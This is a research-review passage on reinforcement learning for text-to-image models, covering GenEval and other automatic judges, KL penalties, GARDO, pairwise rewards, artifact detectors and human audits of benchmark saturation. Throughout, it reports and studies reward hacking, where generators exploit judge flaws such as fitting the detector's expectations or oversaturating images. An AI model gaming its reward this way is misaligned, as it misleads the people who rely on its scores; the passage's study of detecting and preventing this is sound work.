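The trained model was still ahead with one image, which is evidence from an independent judge that it had improved. But its 32-point gain on GenEval corresponded to a gain of fewer than 6 points here. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that near-perfect results on short prompts don't carry over to long ones.

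With many images to choose from, the original model overtook the trained one. Wang and Ying explain this by comparing the two models' scores at each quantile u, where u = 0.5 is a model's median picture for a prompt and u = 0.99 is a picture better than 99% of its output. If ΔQ(u) is the trained model's lead at that quantile, averaged over prompts, its lead after choosing the best of N is

lead(N) = ∫₀¹ ΔQ(u) × N × u^(N−1) du

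With N = 1, all quantiles count equally. With N = 128, the best picture falls on average at quantile 128/129, so the result depends almost entirely on the top few percent of pictures. Training had improved the typical picture and made the rare best ones slightly worse. On prompts with nine or ten atoms, three other methods had the same problem as Flow-GRPO. The single-image score hardly changed, and with 128 images all four trained models scored below the originals.

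This may be compatible with Zhang and Liu's finding that training enabled the model to solve position prompts, because those prompts contain only two objects and one relation. A ten-atom prompt can fail for many other reasons, so better layouts may not be enough to solve it. In Wang and Ying's test, the same judge also chose and scored the images, and the original model's greater variety may give that judge more chances to pick an image it overrates. The original model's two-point lead after selection from 128 images is therefore weak evidence that its best images are really better.

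### Human ratings of a trained checkpoint

Zhang and Liu used the same detector as the reward and no human raters. Bhatnagar tested the public Flow-GRPO checkpoint on 398 new prompts written in GenEval's style. Three people judged whether each image was correct, without being told which model had made it. Of the prompts, 258 contained harder combinations of objects that the reward's detector recognizes, and 140 contained objects that it doesn't.

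The table compares one image from the trained model with one chosen from several that the original model generated. It gives the original model's lead in percentage points, so a negative number means the trained model did better.

| How the original model's image was chosen | All 398 prompts | 319 without a position | 79 with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16, by a VQA model | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
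| The same test with newly drawn images | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| Best of 16, by a larger VQA model | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| Best of 8, by two automatic judges | −9.3 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| Best of 8, by a person | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

The human ratings fit Zhang and Liu's division of skills. On position prompts, a single image from the trained model was correct 92% of the time, while a person found a correct image among eight from the original model for only 52% of the prompts. A single image from the original model can't be correct more often than that, so by human judgment training raised accuracy on these prompts by at least 40 points, a gain far too large to attribute to the reward's detector.

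On the other prompts, one image from the trained model was about as good as the best of three from the original model when a person chose the best. The person looked at the original model's images one after another, which may have favored that model somewhat. Developers could get a similar result on these prompts without training by using best-of-16, but that takes about 16 times as much computation per request. Flow-GRPO's training took roughly 2,000 GPU-hours, according to the owner of its code repository, and Bhatnagar estimates that the savings make up for this after about 267,000 prompts.

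Another count supports the idea that training extended what the model could draw. After people checked the pictures, the trained model had solved 20 prompts that the original had not, and the original had solved 3 that the trained model had not, within 128 attempts per prompt. With 1,024 attempts, the original solved 10 of those 20. Most of the other 10 combined a position with unusual colors, such as "a green laptop left of a pink pizza".

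The ratings also support the explanation that training adapted the images to the detector. On prompts with familiar objects, GenEval's software and the training reward accepted 81–86% of the trained model's correct images, but only 56–70% of the correct images selected from the original model. A different detector, combined with GenEval's color classifier, was also biased toward the trained model, mostly on prompts that mention colors. Part of this bias remained when Bhatnagar replaced the color classifier. Larger objects can't explain the bias, because the trained model's objects were smaller on average.

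A rough calculation shows how much this bias matters for the gain from one image to one image. Bhatnagar's automatic test requires a VQA model and the different detector both to accept an image. By that test, the success rate rose from 41.2% to 68.0%. If the test accepts a share a of correct images and a share b of wrong ones, the true share of correct images is

(measured rate − b) / (a − b)

For the trained model, people's labels give a = 87.4% and b = 7.3%, so about 76% of its images were correct. For the original model, a = 77.9% and b = 11.0% give about 45%, a gain of 31 points. But the original model's a and b come from images that a VQA model had selected, and wrong images that survive selection are probably unusually deceptive. If only 5% of the original model's ordinary wrong images passed, its true rate would be 50% and the gain 26 points. On these prompts, the test's strictness,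 which rejected correct images from both models, seems to have roughly canceled the bias toward the trained model.

Using only a VQA judge in place of the detector would not have solved the measurement problem. The judge accepted 35% of the wrong images among the original model's best-of-16 selections but only 19% of the wrong images from the trained model, so its scores showed no gap between best-of-16 and training. Another VQA model had selected the best-of-16 images, and the two probably missed similar mistakes.

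Two researchers supplied nearly all the human labels, and the prompts closely followed the training templates. The labelers judged whether each picture matched its prompt, not whether it looked good. Their ratings are strong evidence of a real gain on short requests for objects, colors, counts and positions, but they don't measure how much improvement a user would notice with longer or less formulaic prompts.

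## Which safeguards during training work?

The Flow-GRPO model that people rated was trained with one safeguard, the KL penalty. Researchers have since tried to make that penalty more selective, change how training turns scores into model updates, and add judges that catch what the original judge misses.

### The KL penalty

Liu and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on three rewards (GenEval's checks, text accuracy and the preference model PickScore), with and without the penalty. They then generated images for DrawBench's varied prompts and scored the images for quality (DeQA), attractiveness and general preference.

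| Training reward | KL penalty | Result on the trained task | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | GenEval 0.63, text 0.59 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Text accuracy | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Text accuracy | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
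| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 |

On GenEval, the penalty prevented nearly all of the drop in DeQA without lowering the final score. With PickScore as the reward, the quality scores held up without a penalty, but the model converged on a single style and produced nearly the same picture from different starting noises. The scores in the table can't show this loss of variety because each image is scored separately.

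Liu and colleagues argue that a penalty does more than slow training down. Their penalized run took longer but reached the same reward as the unpenalized one, with much better pictures, whereas stopping an unpenalized run early gives up some of the reward. Gao and colleagues had found that a penalty on language models worked like early stopping, but they compared models at the same distance from the original, while Liu and colleagues compared them at the same reward. Both results can hold if the penalized run reaches the same reward while staying closer to the original model.

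Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty lengthens training and that some prompts still produce occasional reward hacking. Developers also have to find the right penalty strength. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), SDXL produced good images at a strength of 10, while the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that strength and worked best at 0.1. Each strength required a separate 32-hour run on an H100 processor.

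A KL penalty matters most when the reward ignores the prompt. *PRDP* (2024) describes training on animal names with an aesthetic predictor that scores the image alone. DDPO, which had no penalty, ended up generating similar images for every prompt. A different method with a KL penalty kept generating the requested animals, although other differences between the methods may have contributed.

### Why a penalty can preserve mistakes

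He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use a known result to explain what the penalty does. If training ran until it could improve no further, the relative probability of two images a and b for a prompt would be

p_new(a) / p_new(b) = p_original(a) / p_original(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model, asked for "a purple bear", draws a toy 1,000 times for every animal. If the judge gives both the same reward, the ratio stays at 1,000 to 1 however long training lasts. If the judge scores the animal 0.2 higher and β is 0.1, toys still outnumber animals by 135 to 1. With β at 0.02, animals outnumber toys by 22 to 1.

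The weaker penalty lets the model correct its mistake, but it also lets the model exploit the judge's mistakes. A flawed image that the judge overrates by 0.2 gains as much as the animal did. The penalty only measures distance from the original model, so it limits both changes equally. Real training stops short of this ideal result, but the formula fits the two public checkpoints. Only the one trained without a penalty learned to draw the animal.

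To test the drawback on counting, He and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked it for 10 or 11, which the original model almost never drew correctly. Each run lasted 2,000 steps.

| Training | 1–9 objects | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Penalty, β = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
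| No penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The stronger penalty clearly held the model back. Every run had the same length, so the table doesn't show whether the penalized models would have caught up if trained longer.

Training can also anchor the generator to real pictures. ReFL does this by adding a denoising loss on captioned images, which pulls the generator toward the data instead of toward its own earlier output and so makes it less likely to preserve old mistakes. The added loss presumably helps little with requests that the captioned images don't cover.

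### Penalizing only suspicious images

GARDO, the method in the last row of the table, applies the penalty to only about 10% of the images in each batch. To find them, it compares how an image ranks under the training reward with how it ranks under two other judges, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward:

suspicion = win rate under the training reward − average win rate under the other judges

The win rate is the share of the batch that the image outscores. An image that beats 95% of the batch on GenEval's checks but only 20% and 30% on the other two judges' scores, an average of 25%, has a suspicion of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, so it would probably receive the penalty. When the other judges also score an image highly, the model can move freely away from the original model on that image.

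GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current one whenever the two drift too far apart, or after a fixed number of steps. This keeps the original model's mistakes from holding training back indefinitely. To preserve variety, it multiplies the advantage of each above-average image by its distance from its nearest neighbor in the group. This rewards good images for looking unlike the others without rewarding bad images for being unusual.

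The table shows results after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval. HPSv3 is a newer model of human preferences.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 0.83 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 0.73 | 15.6 |
| Ordinary penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 0.97 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity step | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 0.90 | 20.0 |
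| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 0.95 | 25.0 |

GARDO matched the unpenalized run on GenEval and avoided most of its damage, though its HPSv3 score still fell slightly below the original model's. ImageReward is weak evidence here because GARDO uses it to choose which images to penalize, whereas HPSv3 and PickScore had no part in training. The table doesn't include an ordinary penalized run that continued until it reached 0.95 on GenEval, which Liu and colleagues showed is possible, so GARDO's demonstrated advantage is mainly speed.

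Replacing the reference model can also make an exploit harder to remove. If the two extra judges miss the exploit, the new reference model will include it, and the penalty will then discourage changes that would undo it.

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) also adjusted the KL penalty during training, in this case for another reinforcement learning method, DiffusionNFT. It reports fewer white backgrounds while rewards stayed high. The evidence for the change in backgrounds is a set of sample images.

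### When scores are almost tied

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can turn tiny, possibly meaningless score differences into large advantages. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage" and consider it a root cause of reward hacking. Their method asks a judge to compare the images in a group two at a time. For a group of G images, the reward of image i is its win rate:

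w_i = (number of images that i beats) / (G − 1)

If the judge ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Pref-GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so tiny differences between images can still produce large advantages. Pairwise comparisons do make the ranking more reliable if the judge can tell two images apart better side by side than by scoring each separately. They also remove the size of the lead from the reward, so one extremely saturated image can't dominate a group by earning an extreme score.

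Comparing images in pairs does not remove a consistent bias. If the judge always picks the darker of two images, the darkest image in a group wins all its comparisons. The method also takes more computation, since a group of eight images requires at least 28 comparisons instead of eight scores.

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with several rewards. They tested it on T2I-CompBench and on their own benchmark, UniGenBench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro checks up to five points for each of 600 prompts.

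| Training reward | UniGenBench | T2I-CompBench | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 48.2 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 46.8 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.8 | 49.2 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 50.2 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 69.5 | 51.9 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Pairwise training did best on every measure, and its largest gains over UnifiedReward were in drawing text and on prompts that require logical reasoning. The pairwise judge, UnifiedReward-Think, was a different model from those that scored single images, so the gain may come from comparing images, a better judge, or both.

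Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, keep the separate scores and change the formula instead. If Δr is an image's reward minus the group average, their advantage is

A = sign(Δr) × |Δr|^(1 + γ)

followed by division by the standard deviation of the whole batch. With γ = 1, a difference one-tenth as large gets one-hundredth of the advantage, so near-ties hardly affect training. Dropping the division within groups is not enough by itself. When He and colleagues did that without a KL penalty, HPSv3 rose only from 6.73 to 6.91, still far below the original model's 9.70.

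Sun and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS and CLIP scores and tested it on GenEval, whose detector was not part of the reward. With DanceGRPO, a method similar to Flow-GRPO, the GenEval score fell from 0.66 to 0.54. With the new formula, it was 0.67. On a set of long prompts, the new formula scored 68.3, better than DanceGRPO's 65.7 but below the original model's 69.2. The formula prevented most of the damage without adding much skill. It also relies on large score differences being trustworthy. If writing "six" on the wall scores much higher than drawing six animals, the formula gives that trick even more influence.

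### Combining judges

Adding a second judge helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Suppose two judges measure the same quality, and each has errors with variance s². If their errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the error in their average score is

s² × (1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging the scores of two equally noisy judges halves the error variance if their errors are independent, but reduces it by only 5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. An exploit that fools both judges still raises the reward as much as before.

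Judges can also miss the same flaw without making an outright error. Grounding DINO and ORM usually give clean and distorted images the same score, and when both tie, their sum ties too. Combining Grounding DINO with HPS couldn't reliably remove the distortions either, because HPS hardly detects them.

A second judge did help with FLUX.1-dev. Training on HPSv2 alone lowered the model's UniGenBench score from 61.3 to 58.8 and produced oversaturated pictures. Adding CLIP raised the score to 61.8, but Wang and colleagues report that some oversaturation remained.

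Extra judges can also slow learning. He et al. trained a model on a mixture of 80% text accuracy, 10% aesthetic score and 10% ImageReward. It learned to draw text much more slowly than a model trained with GARDO, although GARDO uses the same three judges. GARDO uses the aesthetic score and ImageReward only to decide which images to penalize, so the generator doesn't have to raise those scores.

### A judge for malformed objects

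Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward to detect the distortions that the other judges missed. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an existing vision-language model, and asks whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability of "no" as a share of the two answers:

ArtifactReward = p_no / (p_yes + p_no)

One method changed the wording of the question given to the judge model, but not the model's weights. Starting from a one-sentence question, a program collected images that the judge misclassified, had a language model reflect on the errors and rewrite the question, and kept the wordings that best separated clean from distorted images. It then repeated the process. About 200 labeled images were enough. One resulting question lists signs of distortion, such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberately surreal styles.

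ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 image pairs and the distorted one higher in 39, for an accuracy of 0.80. ImageReward was next best at 0.68. The comparison overstates ArtifactReward's advantage if the images used for tuning came from the same pairs.

Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each of their training rewards and to the reward mixture from T2I-R1. Each cell shows GPT-4o's grade on WISE, first without ArtifactReward and then with it.

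| Training reward | Consistency, Janus-Pro-1B | Realism, 1B | Consistency, Janus-Pro-7B | Realism, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.296 → 0.300 | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.416 → 0.426 | 0.475 → 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 → 0.315 | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.445 → 0.447 | 0.517 → 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.321 → 0.334 | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.442 → 0.467 | 0.580 → 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.319 → 0.334 | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.478 → 0.478 | 0.570 → 0.647 |
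| T2I-R1 mixture | 0.337 → 0.344 | 0.495 → 0.558 | 0.466 → 0.495 | 0.593 → 0.645 |

Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in all ten comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.19. Consistency changed much less. Every reward had already raised the smaller model's consistency without ArtifactReward. The larger model trained with HPS scored below the untrained model's consistency of 0.434 even with ArtifactReward, which doesn't take the prompt as input and so can't directly correct a loss of faithfulness.

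The new judge also reduced some of the bright coloring that HPS encourages, which lowered WISE's aesthetic grade for the HPS-trained models, from 0.61 to 0.55 for the smaller one. GPT-4o is a reasonable held-out judge because it is a different model from the one behind ArtifactReward, but it may still miss some of the same defects.

### Automatic scores and human ratings

The main results for these safeguards come mostly from automatic judges, which can be misleading. Wang and colleagues' HPSv2-trained model drew oversaturated images, and their UnifiedReward-trained model drifted toward an unnaturally dark style. Yet in their table, both models scored higher than the original on PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, none of which had supplied the reward. A stable or rising score from a held-out judge therefore can't rule out hacking. A large fall, like the drop in DeQA from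 4.07 to 2.77 without the KL penalty, is stronger evidence that something went wrong.

Tests of prompt match are more convincing when they use a different kind of judge from the reward. Sun and colleagues did this by training on HPS and CLIP scores and testing on GenEval. Liu and colleagues measured the benefit of their KL penalty only with automatic quality scores. Bhatnagar's human raters judged the checkpoint trained with the penalty, and only for prompt match, so their ratings don't show how much the penalty contributed.

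Ba and colleagues had people compare models trained in different ways. Their method, PG-OT, generates 50 images for each training prompt and rates them with four scoring models: CLIP, HPS, ICT and HP. It keeps an image unless another scores at least as high on all four and higher on at least one. Training then pulls the scores of weaker images toward those of the images it kept. This stops once an image reaches the best scores its prompt seems to allow, so a picture of a gray stone isn't pushed to score as high as one of a sunset.

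These targets can also inherit the original model's limits, because if none of the 50 images is correct, the target won't be either. A second stage therefore replaces the fixed targets with the best images found during training. Between the stages, GPT-4o checks for early signs of hacking and, if it finds any, removes the judge responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. Its verdicts agreed with those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 test images.

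Across 300 prompts, the raters preferred PG-OT to the untrained model 76% of the time and to a model trained on a weighted mixture of all four judges 80% of the time. Training on the mixture therefore seems to have brought little visible improvement, if any. The model trained on HP alone came closest to PG-OT, losing 61% of their comparisons, which suggests that choosing a good judge may matter more than adding several weak ones.

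The published percentages are consistent with 93 judgments per comparison. That would give a margin of error of about nine points, so the difference between 76% and 80% could easily be chance. The tests that removed one part of PG-OT at a time used only automatic scores, so it is unclear which part people were responding to.

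## Does GenEval still measure progress?

Researchers still use GenEval to train and test image generators. In 2023, Ghosh and colleagues compared its results with human judgments, using images from two generators and a web search. In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight generators released between 2022 and 2025.

### The human audit

Each of the eight models generated one image for each of GenEval's 553 prompts. Developers had trained six of them to work with expanded prompts, so those six also generated images from longer versions of the same prompts. Three people judged whether each image matched the original prompt, and the majority decided. The audit collected 23,226 judgments on 14 sets of images. The table shows the percentage of images accepted by GenEval and by people. Bagel, an open model from ByteDance, used its optional text reasoning before generating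 each image.

| Generator | GenEval | People | GenEval, longer prompts | People, longer prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – | – |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
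| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

GenEval's score was within about three points of the human score for the two oldest models. For the last four models in the table, which were the state of the art at the time of the audit, it was about 12 points too low on average with the original prompts, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image it was 17.7 points too low. Kamath and colleagues point out that many papers claim progress based on gains of 2 or 3 points.

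GenEval still ranks models in broadly the right order on the original prompts. It agrees with human raters on the better model in 25 of the 28 pairs formed by the eight models. Two of the three disagreements involve Gemini, which people ranked first and GenEval ranked third. On the longer prompts, GenEval and the raters agree on only 8 of 15 pairs, barely better than chance. GenEval ranked Qwen-Image first on these, although human raters scored it lowest of the last four models in the table.

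The human ranking of those four models isn't reliable either. Their scores lie between 94.8 and 96.7, but with 553 images and an accuracy of about 95%, chance alone can move a score by nearly two points in either direction. The test can no longer separate models that score this high, no matter who or what judges the images.

Kamath and colleagues conclude that GenEval has been saturated for more than a year, counting from the release of FLUX.1-dev in August 2024. That conclusion depends on the longer prompts from Bagel's code repository, which specify a layout that the short prompts leave open. For example, the longer prompt for a green bus and a purple microwave puts the bus on the left and the microwave on the right, without overlap. These descriptions raised the share of FLUX.1-dev's images that people accepted from 73% to 95%. On the original prompts, people accepted 93% of Gemini's images,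 so the short prompts can still distinguish some recent models when people judge the results.

### Why the detector rejects correct images

GenEval's detector was trained on COCO photographs, and it seems to rely on the settings in which they show objects. COCO's dining tables usually appear from above, surrounded by chairs or people. When Bagel drew a dining table differently, the detector labeled it a bench with 86% confidence and found no dining table, so GenEval rejected the image. GenEval had accepted a table drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1.

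In another example, the prompt asked for a toothbrush above a bus. Bagel drew both objects in the right places, but the detector classified the toothbrush as a bird. Kamath and colleagues suggest that this happened because toothbrushes in COCO tend to appear in bathrooms or in people's hands, while birds tend to appear in the sky. A better generator is more likely to run into this problem because it can draw unusual combinations that an older one would have failed to draw.

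The color check, which masks the background before CLIP classifies an object's color, works poorly for objects with holes. If the detector includes the gaps between a tennis racket's strings as part of the racket, the grass or wall behind them stays visible and may determine which color CLIP assigns.

GenEval checks position by comparing two-dimensional bounding boxes, although the picture shows a scene with depth. In a natural picture of "a suitcase under a table", the suitcase is between the table's legs, so its box lies inside the table's box. GenEval limits how much the two boxes may overlap, so it will probably reject this picture.

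Human raters also used a broader definition of position than GenEval's rules do. They were told to accept an object as "above" another if it was higher either in the scene or on the flat image. A picture of a cup on a couch, seen from directly overhead, could therefore count as correct even if the cup's bounding box was no higher than the couch's. Some of the disagreement between raters and GenEval comes from this difference, so a better detector wouldn't remove it.

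### Is the detector getting worse?

Kamath and colleagues attribute the growing gap to benchmark drift. But the gap between two average scores can also grow when the detector's error rate stays the same. If people accept a share h of a generator's images, and GenEval accepts a share a of the correct images and a share b of the wrong ones, then

GenEval score = h × a + (1 − h) × b

In 2023, GenEval's judgments differed from the annotators' on 17% of images. Suppose it still rejects 17% of correct images and accepts 17% of wrong ones. A generator that gets half its images right would then get an accurate score, because the two kinds of mistake cancel out. A generator that gets 93% right would score only 78%, because GenEval would reject far more correct images than it would accept wrong ones.

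On the original prompts, this formula comes within four points of GenEval's actual score for all eight models. It gives 45% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which scored 44.8%, and 78% for Gemini, which scored 75.4%. With the longer prompts, the actual scores ranged from about the same as the formula's to eight points higher. Improvement in the generators alone could therefore explain most of the growing gap. The close match for Stable Diffusion 2.1 may also have been partly luck, with many errors in both directions nearly cancelling out.

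Evidence that doesn't depend on the size of the gap makes a stronger case for drift. The detector handles the bench and bird images badly, but two examples can't show how common such errors are. The scores for Qwen-Image and Gemini are more general evidence. On the original prompts, people accepted almost the same share of images from each, but GenEval scored Qwen-Image six points higher. On the longer prompts, Qwen-Image still scored five points higher, although people slightly preferred Gemini. The detector apparently accepts a larger share of Qwen-Image's correct images than of Gemini's.

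Kamath and colleagues also found signs of drift in another kind of judge, VQAScore. On their newer benchmark, GenEval 2, it became less accurate for generators released after the VQA model used to compute it. They measured accuracy by how well VQAScore separated correct images from wrong ones, so a rising share of correct images would not by itself lower the result.

For anyone comparing two models, the unevenness of GenEval's errors matters more than their cause, because an equal error for every model wouldn't change the ranking. On the original prompts, its scores were too low by amounts ranging from 8.9 points for Bagel to 17.7 for Gemini, a difference several times as large as the gains that papers usually report.

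### GPT-5.5's check of rejected images

Mun and colleagues ran the original GenEval benchmark on images from EPIC, their method of checking and repairing images, and GenEval rejected 227 of them. Another model, GPT-5.5, then judged whether each rejected image met its prompt's requirements, and accepted 190 of them, or 84%.

| GenEval task | Images rejected | Accepted by GPT-5.5 | GenEval score | Score if GPT-5.5 is right |
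|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 3 | 3 | 99.1 | 100 |
| Two objects | 16 | 16 | 96.0 | 100 |
| Counting | 41 | 35 | 87.2 | 98.1 |
| Colors | 41 | 29 | 89.1 | 96.8 |
| Position | 36 | 32 | 91.0 | 99.0 |
| Attribute binding | 90 | 75 | 77.5 | 96.3 |
| All six tasks | 227 | 190 | 90.0 | 98.4 |

The last column is calculated from the counts, assuming GenEval's usual four images per prompt. Attribute binding changes the most. It looks like EPIC's one serious weakness under GenEval's scoring, but its score is close to those of the other tasks if the disputed images are counted as correct.

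In many of the disputed rejections, the detector simply missed an object, such as the baseball bat in a picture of a bat and a fork. In others, it counted only two of three apples, or CLIP classified a red apple as pink. GenEval also rejected a green tennis racket as brown, which may be due to the masking problem.

GPT-5.5 can also make mistakes, and it may be too lenient. If it accepted half of all wrong images and never rejected a correct one, its 37 rejections would mean that 74 of the 227 images were wrong. GenEval would still have wrongly rejected the other 153, about two-thirds. The general finding therefore doesn't depend on GPT-5.5 being especially accurate, although the 98.4% figure does.

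GPT-5.5 also checked only the images that GenEval had rejected. GenEval presumably accepted some images by mistake, so 98.4% would be an upper limit on EPIC's accuracy even if all of GPT-5.5's verdicts were right.

The disputed images are numerous enough to affect comparisons between methods. In the same test, choosing the best of 32 images scored 96.4%, 6.4 points more than EPIC. The images that GPT-5.5 accepted account for 8.4 points, which is more than that gap. Nobody audited the best-of-32 images that GenEval rejected, so the scores don't show which method follows these prompts better. Mun and colleagues left the reported scores unchanged and relied on GenEval 2 for their main results.

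### Half a point between methods

By 2026, methods that work in different ways had reached nearly the same GenEval score. RAISE, which searches over prompts and images, had a reported score of 0.94, and the prompt rewriter SCOPE raised Qwen-Image to 0.95. In Mun and colleagues' test, best-of-32 scored 96.4% and RAISE scored 96.3%.

Scores are even closer among models trained on GenEval itself. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, introduced TP-GRPO, a variant of Flow-GRPO. The original method gives every denoising step of an image the same credit. TP-GRPO estimates the effect of each step separately by finishing the image without further random noise from the states before and after it:

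credit for a step = reward of the image finished after the step − reward of the image finished before it

When a step reverses a fall or rise in the reward, TP-GRPO credits it with the total change in reward from that step to the final image. The method's two versions differ in how strictly they define these turning points.

Tong and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) with each method in the same setup. They used only the central part of a competing method, TempFlow-GRPO, to isolate its effect. The last three columns give automatic scores for quality, attractiveness and general preference on DrawBench prompts.

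| Training method | GenEval | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6029 | 3.83 | 5.38 | 0.60 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.9673 | 3.86 | 5.22 | 0.88 |
| TempFlow-GRPO, central part | 0.9703 | 3.40 | 5.08 | 0.86 |
| TP-GRPO, looser definition | 0.9714 | 3.96 | 5.35 | 0.93 |
| TP-GRPO, stricter definition | 0.9725 | 3.98 | 5.25 | 0.87 |

On GenEval, the best and worst of the four trained models are 0.52 points apart, or about 12 images out of 2,212 (four per prompt). Chance can move a score at this level by about 0.7 points in either direction, so the order of the four could easily change with new random seeds.

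Differences between laboratories are larger still. Liu and colleagues reported 0.63 for the untrained SD3.5-M and 0.95 after Flow-GRPO. In Tong and colleagues' setup, the untrained model scored almost 0.03 lower and the Flow-GRPO run finished nearly 0.02 higher. A new method compared with the older published figure of 0.95 could therefore look like an advance without being better than Flow-GRPO.

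The four models are easier to tell apart by image quality. The TempFlow-GRPO version scored well below the original model on DeQA, while both versions of TP-GRPO scored above it. Tong and colleagues report seeing no reward hacking in the images, but their comparison uses automatic scores and no human ratings.

GenEval's use as a training reward is also spreading to faster generators. *Flow-Map GRPO* (Li, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) extends this kind of training to models that produce an image in only a few steps, and uses GenEval as one of its rewards.

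### Comparing models trained on the judge with others

GenEval can lose its value because generators have solved the task, because their images have drifted from the kind the detector was trained on, or because developers train on the detector's scores. The human audit shows that generators have solved the task for the longer prompts, and it gives some evidence of drift. It wasn't designed to test the effect of training on the detector's scores.

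Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL came out before GenEval, so nobody could have trained them on it. For the other six models, Kamath and colleagues don't say whether the developers used a GenEval-type reward. The question matters most for Qwen-Image, whose developers used reinforcement learning with a reward model they described only in general terms. Either a reward similar to GenEval's or training data that happened to resemble COCO photographs would explain why the detector accepts more of Qwen-Image's images than Gemini's.

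The audit nevertheless supports an inference about models that were trained on the detector. People accepted 93.1% of Gemini's images, while GenEval accepted 75.4%. Even if every image that GenEval accepted was correct, it accepted at most

75.4 / 93.1 = 81%

of Gemini's correct images. A generator that drew the way Gemini does but never made a mistake would therefore score no more than about 81%. A score of 97% requires images that the detector almost always accepts, so being correct is not enough. The objects must also look the way the detector expects.

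Training on GenEval's reward can improve both accuracy and conformity to these expectations, and the reward doesn't distinguish between them. If a generator's images are correct 95% of the time and the detector accepts 85% of the correct ones, the score is 0.95 × 0.85, or about 81%, ignoring wrong images that pass. Correcting every remaining mistake would add four points, while drawing the same scenes in a way the detector always recognizes would add 14. As the generator becomes more accurate, a larger share of the available reward comes from conformity.

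Bhatnagar's human ratings suggest that this happened with the public Flow-GRPO checkpoint, whose correct images passed GenEval's checks more often than the original model's did. Suppose both models drew 90% of their images correctly. Even using the pair of measured acceptance rates with the smallest gap, 81% for the trained model and 70% for the original, the trained model would score 73% and the original 63%, a ten-point lead due entirely to the detector. This again ignores wrong images that pass. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because a VQA model or a person had picked the original model's images from several candidates, and acceptance rates may differ for other generators.

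This can happen even if the trained model's score is accurate, as long as the other model's score is too low. Human judges confirmed the checkpoint's gains on position prompts, and its GenEval score may be more accurate than Gemini's. But these scores aren't enough to show that SD3.5-M with Flow-GRPO, at 95%, follows prompts better than Gemini, at 75%. The order is reversed on GenEval 2, where the Flow-GRPO checkpoint scored 0.235 with one image in Wang and Ying's test and Gemini scored 0.446 in Kamath and colleagues' test, though the two tests may have used different settings.

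Two models trained on GenEval's reward are easier to compare, but the same problem can remain. They may differ in how much of their gain comes from accuracy and how much from conformity to the scorer, particularly if their KL penalties let them move different distances from the original model.

### What a GenEval score can still show

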